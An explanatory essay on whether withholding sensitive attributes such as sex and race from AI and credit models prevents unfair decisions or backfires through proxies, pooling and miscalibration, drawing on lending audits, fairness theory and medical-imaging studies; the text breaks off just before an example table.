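# Whether withholding sensitive information from AI systems protects people or backfires

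## What is withheld from an AI system, and what is that meant to prevent?

People withhold information from an AI system so that it cannot use the information to wrong or endanger anyone. Banks leave sex and race out of the models that score loan applicants. Employers delete names from résumés before a screening program reads them, office workers mask personal details before pasting a letter into a chatbot, and some developers remove hazardous texts from a language model's training data. The measure is inexpensive and easy to explain. Its weakness is that a capable system may be able to use the remaining data to guess what was withheld.

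Goldman Sachs, which set the credit limits for the Apple Card, gave a typical defence of withholding sensitive information in November 2019. David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, had written on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets and she had the higher credit score. Other customers told similar stories. *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) quoted the reply of Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, that when someone applies, "we do not know your gender or marital status". *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) explained the reasoning that a bank can hardly discriminate against women if it cannot tell which applicants are women.

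The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and cleared the bank, though people sometimes retell the case as one of a lender caught discriminating. The investigators did not accept the missing field as an answer and examined the outcomes. *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Halio said that many people with surprisingly low limits held only supplementary cards on a spouse's account, which left them with little credit history of their own. The department also found couples in which only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. Arrangements like these can work against married women, and they reach the model through the credit file without any entry for sex or marriage.

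### How a model learns, and what a proxy is

Developers train a credit model on records of past borrowers. Each record lists inputs, such as income, debts and missed payments, and whether the person repaid. A training program predicts each borrower's risk of default, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the weight it gives each input to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer stops changing the weights, and the lender uses the model to estimate new applicants' risk of default.

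This procedure gives weight to any input that improves the prediction, whether it causes default or merely correlates with it. If earlier lending was skewed, the records carry the skew into the model, a problem the New York State Department of Financial Services calls "legacy bias".

A *sensitive attribute* is a fact about a person, such as race, sex, age or health, whose use could harm or wrong them. A sensitive attribute named in a law is a *protected attribute*. A *proxy* is a permitted input that carries information about a sensitive attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of names on a résumé, which can reveal gender, and notes that a combination of items, such as a browsing history, can do so too. A proxy may also be useful for its official purpose. A postcode, for example, can give a lender information about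 both house prices and race, and the lender cannot remove only the information about race.

A *blind* model makes decisions without receiving the sensitive attribute, while an *aware* model receives it. Researchers also call blind models "unaware", and the hope that withholding the attribute will prevent unfair decisions "fairness through unawareness". Few researchers expect this to work. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects the idea in one sentence because other inputs often encode the same attribute. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, calls it a "folk theory". These dismissals can be too quick, because how well the other inputs substitute for the missing attribute depends on the data.

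### Where information can be withheld

The most thorough way to withhold information from an AI system is never to collect it. US credit rules limit what a lender may request. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that European data protection law restricts the collection of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. People also withhold information themselves. For example, someone applying for a job in a field dominated by the other sex may leave the question about sex blank. Wang and colleagues distinguish leaving an attribute out on purpose from not having it. The model's inputs look the same in both cases, but a firm that has the data can later decide to use them.

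A firm can collect a sensitive attribute but keep it out of its decisions. A bank, for example, might store applicants' sex in a separate file and open it only to check its own results. US rules leave some room for this. According to the official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the current federal credit rule, a lender may use some information in a "self-test" of its compliance but may not weigh that information when judging an applicant.

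A developer can also use the protected attribute in training but withhold it when the model makes decisions. Hardt and colleagues assume that the training data contain the inputs, the outcome and the protected attribute, while the finished predictor can work from the inputs alone. This lets the developer measure gaps between groups and correct for them during training, without applicants having to disclose the attribute when the model is used.

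Sensitive information is harder to remove from text than from a table, because text has no column to delete. *Redaction* means deleting or masking identifying or sensitive details before a model or a reader sees the text, and someone has to find every one of them. A résumé without a name may still suggest the applicant's gender if it mentions captaining a women's hockey team.

Developers can also erase the attribute inside the model. Before producing an output, a model turns each input into a long list of internal numbers, called the input's *representation*. Erasure alters the model so that the attribute can no longer be inferred from these numbers, while preserving as much other information as possible. The input may still contain the attribute, but the later steps of the computation do not receive it.

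*Data filtering*, which means removing chosen material from a model's training data, can serve a different purpose. The developer often withholds general knowledge rather than a fact about the person the model is judging. For example, a company that does not want its language model to explain how to make a virus more dangerous might remove the relevant papers before training.

### Fair decisions, privacy and the prevention of misuse

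These practices serve three aims, and it is easy to claim success at one on the evidence for another.

If the aim is fair decisions, withholding succeeds when the decisions treat groups alike by some stated measure. In lending, checking this requires looking at who got the loans, because the list of inputs isn't enough to show it. Whether an analyst could guess each applicant's sex from the file doesn't matter for this aim.

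Withholding protects privacy if someone who has the remaining data, or the model's output, cannot work out the missing fact (*attribute inference*) or link an anonymous record to a named person (*re-identification*). The natural measure is *recoverability*, or how well one can predict the sensitive attribute from what is left after its removal. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies this way, by training a second model solely to predict the attribute. A chatbot might give every user equally good advice and still fail on privacy if it can identify who wrote an anonymised letter.

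Withholding information to prevent misuse is meant to protect third parties from the user. It succeeds if someone intent on harm gets no material help from the model, even after some effort. Success therefore depends on what the model can do, and the number of files removed is at best indirect evidence of that.

The aims of protecting privacy and preventing discrimination can also conflict. If a bank never records its customers' sex, they gain a little privacy, but the bank loses the simplest way to find out whether women fare worse.

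### What "fairer" can mean

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model assigns each applicant a default risk of either 10 percent or 60 percent. The lender approves everyone at 10 percent and refuses everyone at 60 percent. The numbers are invented, and they include how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| | Group A | Group B |
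|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default (base rate) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Defaulters among those scored at 10% risk | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Defaulters among those scored at 60% risk | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Applicants approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
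| Approved, among those who would default | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, here default. It is twice as high in group B.

*Calibration by group* requires a risk score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent risk should default in each group. The model meets this requirement. Calibration concerns only the score, as *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses, so the lender's decisions don't affect whether it holds.

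*Demographic parity* requires each group to receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The lender approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, so it falls far short of parity.

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires each group to have the same error rates, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. The lender fails this as well. Among people who would have repaid, those in group B are four times as likely to be refused as those in group A. Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which applies only to people who would repay.

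The lender can therefore truthfully call its model fair while a critic, accepting the same figures, truthfully calls it unfair. In a similar public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, critics pointed to unequal errors and defenders pointed to calibration.

To achieve demographic parity, the lender could approve 600 people from each group by turning away 200 low-risk applicants from group A and accepting 200 high-risk applicants from group B, chosen at random. But it would then refuse about 33 percent of the reliable borrowers in group A and 27 percent of those in group B, so the error rates would still be unequal, with the gap in refusals reversed. Defaults on its 1,200 loans would rise from 120 to 220. To achieve equalized odds instead, the lender could approve about 615 people from group A and 538 from group B, again choosing partly at random.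 Both kinds of error would then be roughly 31 percent in both groups, but demographic parity would not hold. Either repair requires the lender to know each applicant's group, which a blind lender does not.

A better score would help only up to a point. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three requirements: the score should be calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions is close to true. In the invented example, the people who would repay have an average risk score of 15 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. The theorem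 covers any method of scoring, so a lender cannot avoid the trade-off by removing group membership from the inputs.

Even a lender that predicted every default correctly would violate demographic parity, because it would approve 800 people from group A and 600 from group B. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious objection to demographic parity, but it is weaker for anyone who distrusts the records of who defaulted.

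Those records can misstate the true outcome more for one group than for another, and a model that learns from them then has *label bias*. Suppose that 100 of the 400 "defaulters" in group B had repaid, and that all 100 were in the 60 percent class. The true risk in that class would be 43 percent, yet a check against the same faulty records would still show perfect calibration. Credit files have this kind of fault. The New York State Department of Financial Services noted that payday lenders do not typically report the loans that people pay off, while unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) discusses models that predict arrest as a stand-in for criminal behaviour, although arrests also depend on where the police patrol. Because demographic parity ignores recorded outcomes, errors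 in them cannot distort it, but a lender also cannot use it to identify which refusals were mistakes.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, *disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The CFPB explicitly says this includes using a proxy chosen for that purpose.

*Disparate impact* means unjustified unequal results from a rule that is neutral on its face. Under the older federal guidance on credit, *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, a neutral rule with unequal results is lawful if it meets a legitimate business need and no alternative with less unequal results could reasonably meet that need as well.

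A lender that deletes the column for sex has a fairly good reply to an accusation of disparate treatment, provided it did not choose its other inputs to stand in for sex. The deletion is a much weaker reply to an accusation of disparate impact, which concerns results and does not depend on what the lender knew. The CFPB's 2026 rule no longer recognises disparate impact in lending, though the concept survives in other fields, such as employment and housing. Many machine-learning papers use the phrase more loosely, to mean a gap in decision rates, whether or not it is justified. One common version sets the threshold at 80 percent of the favoured group's rate, so group B, approved at half the rate of group A, falls below it.

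## What does a model do when a sensitive attribute is taken away?

A model trained without a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, in effect estimates it from the other inputs. Nobody has to program this, and the model need not contain a separate step that infers the attribute. This happens because training favours accurate predictions, and when two groups have different outcomes, any input that correlates with group membership makes predictions more accurate.

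### The blind prediction is an average over groups

Let *Y* be the outcome, *x* the permitted inputs and *s* the sensitive attribute. Write *f(x, s)* for the average outcome among people in group *s* who have inputs *x*. The best aware model predicts *f(x, s)* for each person. The best blind model predicts

E[Y | x] = Σₛ P(s | x) · f(x, s)

where P(s | x) is the share of people with inputs *x* who belong to group *s*. In words, the blind prediction is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely each group is given the other inputs. "Best" means having the smallest average squared error, and a real model trained on limited data only comes near it. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, derive the formula for insurers, which in the European Union may not use a customer's sex to set prices.

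Suppose that 80 percent of loan applicants in group A repay and 50 percent in group B, wherever they live, and that equal numbers apply from two postcodes. Group B makes up 90 percent of applicants in the first postcode and 10 percent in the second. A blind model, which is given postcode but not group, predicts a repayment chance of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 for everyone in the first postcode and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 for everyone in the second. These predictions differ by 24 percentage points, even though postcode has no effect of its own and an aware model, which is also given group, would ignore it.

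The score of a group A applicant in the first postcode falls from 0.80 to 0.53 because most of their neighbours are in group B, while the score of a group B applicant in the second rises from 0.50 to 0.77 because most of theirs are in group A. On average, group A now scores about 0.75 and group B about 0.55. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 30 points to 19, but the lender achieves this by scoring people on who lives near them. With no proxies, everyone would score 0.65, but better proxies would widen the gap again. As P(s | x) approaches 0 or 1, the blind prediction approaches the aware one, and deleting the attribute changes almost nothing.

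Deleting the attribute is harmless, however good the proxies are, if *f(x, s)* is the same for every group, because the weights then make no difference. Lindholm and colleagues construct an example in which the average insurance claim depends only on one permitted factor, while a second permitted factor has a correlation of 0.9 with the protected attribute. An insurer could guess the attribute quite well from the second factor, but the best price doesn't depend on that factor, so the blind and aware prices are the same. That price still violates both demographic parity and equalized odds, because the first factor is slightly correlated with the attribute too. Lindholm and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic, but it shows that a gap between groups does not prove that a model has used a proxy.

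One way to fix this is to keep the average in the formula but use the same weights for everybody. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a price of this kind, in which each group's weight is typically its share of all customers. In the loan example, both postcodes would then get 0.65. But to estimate *f(x, s)* in the first place, the company needs records of the attribute it is trying not to use.

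Employers seem to fill gaps in a similar way. Many US states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among the employers that had to drop the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more afterwards. Agan and Starr's preferred explanation is that employers exaggerated the real racial difference in conviction rates, so people may do worse than the formula would. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, estimated from survey data that the laws cut employment among young Black men without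 a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. That estimate is less certain, because Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the laws had been coded and found a similar effect in the same survey but no detectable effect in a larger one. Shoag and Veuger (2021), in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods*, found that employment rose among residents of those neighborhoods. The dispute is mostly about total employment and doesn't undermine the callback experiment, though that experiment covered only two places and the first stage of hiring.

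### How the other weights shift

Many scoring models multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If a developer removes a sensitive attribute and refits such a model, the weights on inputs correlated with that attribute change to include some of its effect. Suppose the outcome Y equals 2X − 3S, where S is the sensitive attribute, and S rises by 0.2 on average for each extra unit of X. An extra unit of X still raises Y by 2 directly, but it also tends to come with 0.2 more of S, which lowers Y by 0.6. Without S, the fitted weight on X changes from 2 to 1.4.

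Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2017) gives the general rule that the weight on X shifts by the attribute's own effect multiplied by Cov(X, S)/Var(X), or how much S rises per unit of X. Collecting more data doesn't remove the shift, which disappears only if the attribute has no effect or is uncorrelated with X. The weight of 1.4 is right for predicting Y from X alone, but it misstates what X itself contributes, which matters when the employer or lender wants to reward X for its own sake.

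Žliobaitė's own example is an invented society that pays people 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and then takes 500 away from immigrants. Her data contain five immigrants and five natives, and the immigrants have less education on average. A data scientist who leaves out ethnicity and fits a line to these records gets a salary of 602 plus 128 per year of education. The extra 28 per year is ethnicity in disguise. Žliobaitė would instead fit the model with ethnicity included and then replace the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone, which resembles the insurers' repair. If the constant is the average penalty of 250, the rule becomes 750 plus 100 per year. Applied to her ten people, the rules give these averages:

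| | Immigrants | Natives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries in the data | 900 | 1,660 | 760 |
| Blind rule | 1,114 | 1,447 | 333 |
| Rule with the ethnicity term held constant | 1,150 | 1,410 | 260 |

Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the attribute is "likely to amplify discrimination", but her numbers support a narrower claim. The blind rule leaves a larger gap than education alone would justify (333 against 260), but a much smaller one than the society had before. Whether it counts as progress depends on which of these gaps is used for comparison. The blind rule is especially harsh on workers with little schooling. A native with one year of education earned 1,100 in the data and would get 730 under the rule.

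### One rule for groups that differ

Blind predictions can go wrong even when the remaining inputs can't be used to infer group membership. Suppose that among applicants with five years' experience, 40 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women would do the job well, perhaps because women had to be better to stay in the field that long. Suppose also that three quarters of applicants are men at every level of experience, so experience doesn't help predict sex. A blind model gives everyone with five years' experience a score of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475. An employer that interviews only people who score above 0.5 then turns away all the women with five years' experience, whom an aware model would have scored at 0.7.

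This mechanism is called *pooling*. The developer fits one rule to everyone, and the rule mostly follows the larger group, so it gives inaccurate results when the same input means something else for other people. The formula above covers pooling, since the larger group has the larger weight. But pooling needs a different remedy, because deleting proxies doesn't help the women in this example, where there are none.

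Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a company's past applicants in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, a demonstration for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. About two thirds of the applicants were men, and the data recorded only each person's experience, gender and whether the company hired them. Many suitable women had less experience than suitable men. A model trained on experience and gender corrected for this by giving men a small penalty. It predicted 77 percent of the hiring decisions correctly, and 27 percent of the people it selected were women. When Reid and O'Callaghan removed gender and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 74 percent and the share of women among those selected fell to 17 percent. The model now pooled men and women, treating less experience as a sign of lower suitability in everyone. Experience also served as a rough proxy for gender, which a simple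 classifier could predict from it with 66 percent accuracy.

Reid and O'Callaghan designed the simulation so that experience would understate women's suitability, so it proves that deletion can backfire but not how often it does. Results from real data are mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports the effects of dropping the sensitive attribute in four policy settings. The models for education crowdfunding and student outcomes became somewhat fairer, though gaps remained in both, and the student outcomes models lost a moderate amount of precision. In a project on the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models somewhat less fair on average. In a housing safety project, dropping the attribute made no difference to fairness or accuracy.

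### What can be recovered and what gets used

Analysts usually measure recoverability by the *AUC* of the second model, which predicts the attribute. AUC is the chance that this model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, among people who were not in its training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. Analysts can give the second model either the main model's inputs or the main model's representation of them.

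Models can often recover a withheld attribute from data that look innocuous. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, reported that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A low recoverability score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a different method might recover more. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, withheld attributes such as age and income from survey and census data, then arranged the records on a map that puts similar people close together. One axis of the map correlated at up to 0.85 with a withheld attribute. None of five more common methods of condensing data exceeded 0.44 on the same records. An auditor who had tried only those five would have underestimated how much the data revealed about the withheld attributes.

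The harm a recoverable attribute does depends partly on the quality of the training data. Ceccon and colleagues took datasets on income, crime, credit and medicine and damaged the training data in controlled ways. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, or added a noisy copy of the attribute as an extra input. Then they tested the models on undamaged data. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the literature, but strong proxies combined with label bias could do far more. This is because false records lower *f(x, s)* for one group, and the blind model can use the proxies to apply the lower figure to that group's members.

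A model that could exploit a sensitive attribute may not be doing so. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with imaginary banks that serve four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. A bank that refuses applicants from both Black postcodes is using postcode as a proxy for race. A bank that refuses applicants from one white and one Black postcode is not, although it has the same information. A third bank lends only to people who are keen to have a loan in the white postcodes, and only to people who are not keen, and will probably decline, in the Black postcodes. If exactly half the applicants in every postcode are keen, the bank's approval rates are identical for both races, so comparing them would not reveal the discrimination.

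Datta and colleagues say a model has *proxy use* of a protected attribute if the result of some step in its computation is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the final decision. They require the result and the attribute to predict each other, because otherwise almost any rich set of inputs would count as a proxy. To measure influence, they replace the result of the step with the one for a randomly chosen person and see how often the decision changes. The devious bank's program has proxy use of race because it first sorts the postcodes by race.

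To run the test, an auditor must be able to read the model's code and must have records that include the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues assume that a person, not the test, will judge whether each proxy use is acceptable, since a business may have a legitimate need for the information. Their method suits decision trees and similar models, which break naturally into steps. Deep neural networks are much harder to break into steps, and researchers debate, mainly in medical imaging, whether these networks use the sensitive attributes they could recover.

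### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) started the argument by showing that neural networks could identify a patient's race from medical images. Radiologists widely believed that nobody could do this from an X-ray. The networks, trained on patients' self-reported race, achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They still performed well on images from other hospitals.

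They then looked for the cue that revealed race but could not find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, and some signal remained even when they shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels. A hospital that wanted to hide race from a model would therefore not know what to remove from the image.

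Later researchers traced part of this ability to how hospitals take the X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review work that attributes much of it to technical settings such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, and other work that recovered race from only a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, also attributes the ability largely to non-biological factors. In heart ultrasound, according to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well across institutions but did much worse on race, which they seemed to infer from other patient characteristics. Models can clearly detect race from X-rays, but these findings don't settle how, because Gichoya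 and colleagues had found that the networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

Training a network to find race in medical images shows only that the images contain that information. For patients, it matters whether a network trained to find disease uses it. Such a network's last layer turns its internal representation of the image into a diagnosis. Researchers commonly test for use of race by freezing the rest of the network and training a new last layer to predict race instead. Gichoya and colleagues ran this test, found that the new layer could predict race, and warned of an "enormous risk" for medical imaging.

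Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, object that the test can show that a model doesn't use an attribute, but not that it does. Imagine a model that sorts coloured shapes by colour, using two measurements. The same measurements, weighted differently, might sort the objects perfectly by shape. A new last layer could then identify the shape every time, even though shape plays no part in the model's decision about colour. The test can't detect this because it discards the original last layer, which determines how the model uses the measurements.

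How much information about race such tests recover also varies a great deal. Sutariya and Petersen predicted race from a disease model trained with several precautions against bias and got an AUC of only about 0.64, far below what a network trained to predict race can reach. They also cite a finding by Glocker's group that disease models encode race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which can hardly have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

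Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether models use such attributes. They ran 230,697 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital through general-purpose image models and subtracted from each representation the part that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute. Then they retrained the disease classifier on what was left and measured how far its AUC fell. Race was easy to recover (0.83 on average), but subtracting it lowered the AUC by only 0.0015. Sex was easier still to recover (0.94), and subtracting it lowered the AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover than either (0.77), but subtracting it lowered the AUC by 0.018, more than for any other attribute. The best predictor of the drop was how strongly the attribute was associated with the disease among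 the patients. The averaging formula would lead one to expect this, because estimating an attribute helps little if it barely changes the outcome.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction was incomplete. A more flexible model could still recover race from the altered representations with an AUC of 0.91, so their result concerns only the information that a linear classifier can extract. When they tried a nonlinear removal method on five of the attributes, race and sex again mattered least.

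Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, present the main evidence on the other side. They trained many versions of the same disease models and found that versions from which an attribute was easier to recover tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82, with 0.71 for race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They conclude that the models do take demographic shortcuts.

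The correlations are strong, but they have another possible explanation. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which attends only to signs of disease will still reveal group membership if the disease is more common in one group. They warn that forcing this information out of the model can create new bias. Differences in how common a disease is can also produce gaps in error rates. Glocker and colleagues checked for this by resampling their test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates. The gaps mostly closed for the label "no finding", which means a healthy-looking X-ray. Some remained for pleural effusion, which the model still missed more often in Black patients.

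Kim's and Yang's results also conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. An AUC depends only on how well a model ranks patients, while Yang and colleagues counted the errors on either side of a fixed cut-off. A model that used race to lower every Black patient's score by the same small amount would still rank patients within each group the same way, and its overall AUC might barely change. But Black patients who had been just above the cut-off would drop below it and go undiagnosed.

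## What does lending show about leaving out sex and race?

Lenders use risk scores to approve loans and set interest rates, so a small error in one group's scores can cost its members money even if the model ranks borrowers well overall. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) measured such errors at a large US online lending platform, whose model excludes race and sex to comply with the law. Because of the exclusion, women paid more than their risk justified and Black borrowers paid less.

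The platform makes unsecured personal loans, and software alone decides who gets one and at what rate. Coots and colleagues obtained the records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including every input to the platform's risk model and every monthly repayment. Auditors without such data often compare approval rates, but these can differ simply because one group is more creditworthy. Other auditors compare men with women, or racial groups with each other, among applicants with the same inputs. A model blind to sex and race always passes this test, because it gives applicants with the same inputs the same score, even when it is badly wrong about one group.

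### Why the researchers compared profits

Coots and colleagues used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If a lender judges risk accurately and sets its rates to match, the extra interest from riskier borrowers makes up for their extra defaults, and loans to every group earn about the same. If loans to one group earn more, that group has probably paid too much for its risk. They measured profit by the annualised internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments would exactly pay back the sum lent. It accounts for missed payments and for when the money came in.

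Comparing default rates would be simpler but can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone with a default risk below 10 percent. Among the women it approves, half have a risk of 2 percent and half 8 percent. Among the men, one fifth have a risk of 2 percent and four fifths 8 percent. The women will default 5 percent of the time and the men 6.8 percent, although the lender held both to the same standard. Statisticians call this problem *inframarginality*, and it arises because the average risk of approved borrowers depends on how far below the cut-off they fall as well as on where the cut-off is. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), FinDev Gateway's guide for lenders, overlooks this when it infers from women's lower average risk that they must have faced a stricter standard, which may be true but doesn't follow from the averages.

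The platform sets each borrower's rate according to risk, so comparing profits largely avoids the problem. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent, and men's loans were also less profitable within each racial group. The last two columns of the table give the researchers' estimates of what would change if the model received race and sex.

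| | Default rate | Average interest rate | Lender's yearly return | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White borrowers | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% | +1 point | little change |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% | +1.5 points | little change |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

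Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than White borrowers, which wasn't enough to cover their additional defaults. On a three-year loan of $9,400, 0.8 points comes to a modest sum, roughly $40 a year.

Two innocent explanations don't account for the gaps. One is that the lender was cautious and wanted a higher return on riskier loans. It did, but it set above-average targets for Black borrowers and for men, which should have made their loans more profitable. The other is that Black borrowers and men were better at turning down bad offers. However, the gaps remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested.

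### How the blind model went wrong

The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Its predictions were well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it clearly understated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated that of women. The platform's model appears to have made the same errors, because among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

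The researchers then trained an aware model, which also received race and sex. Its AUC was 0.667, against 0.665 for the blind model, a difference well within the margin of error. But the aware model was calibrated for every group. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that race and sex made no difference.

Coots and colleagues can't say what the permitted inputs fail to capture. One possibility is that some borrowers can get help from relatives or friends in a bad month, which credit files don't record. The blind model did not infer race and sex well enough to make up for the missing information. With perfect proxies, its predictions would have led to the same higher rates for Black borrowers as the aware model's. In this case, withholding race changed the decisions, and the weakness of the proxies for sex hurt women.

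Adding the two attributes would correct the prices, but under US law it would be disparate treatment. A lender could instead look for new permitted inputs that close the gaps, though Coots and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what they would be. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, Goldman Sachs tried something similar with the Apple Card. It let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of buying Apple devices, but stopped when this did not make its decisions more accurate.

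### Checking the result against recorded race

US lenders cannot legally ask most applicants their race, so the platform guessed it from surnames and addresses, and guessed sex from first names. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the differences between them look smaller. Coots and colleagues accept that the true gaps may be larger than they found.

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census records, so they did not have to guess people's race. They studied VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score that excludes race, income, address and age. Among people with a score of 650, the share who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years was 61 percent for Black people, 52 percent for Hispanic people, 47 percent for White people and 39 percent for Asian people. The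 score therefore understates Black borrowers' risk relative to White borrowers', as the platform's model apparently did.

The company behind the score had reported in 2022 that the score was free of such bias, but it had used the racial mix of each postcode in place of individual race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that finding and traced it mainly to the use of postcodes, so a poor proxy for race can hide a large error. They also cite Blattner and Nelson (2024), who found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, and they do not resolve the disagreement.

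There is less evidence that models blind to sex overcharge women. Bakker and colleagues found that men and women have nearly identical average scores, but did not report whether a man and a woman with the same score are equally likely to repay. Coots and colleagues cite one other study, of subprime borrowers, in which credit scores overstated women's risk.

Repayment records also exist only for people who got a loan. If a lender turned away reliable Black applicants at random and charged the rest correctly, its profits would be the same for every group, and Becker's test would not detect the discrimination. The audit's main result is therefore about prices. Its estimates of how approvals would change are less certain, because they apply a model trained on borrowers to people the platform had refused.

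### A simulation under three kinds of law

An earlier study also concluded that leaving out gender hurts women. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to simulate a firm under three legal regimes. In the first, as in Singapore, the firm may collect applicants' gender and use it in its model. In the second, as in the European Union, it may collect gender but not use it to decide on individuals. In the third, as in the United States, it may not collect or use gender.

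*How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, reports that without gender data, discrimination was about 2.8 times as high and profit about 0.25 percent lower. The researchers define discrimination as a gap in *positive predictive value*, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have been turning away women who were as reliable as the men it accepted.

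INSEAD Knowledge explains the result with an example of pooling, in which women with three years' work experience are as creditworthy as men with five. It gives no repayment rates, but invented ones make the steps easier to follow. Suppose the lender wants at least an 88 percent chance of repayment, and the true chances are these:

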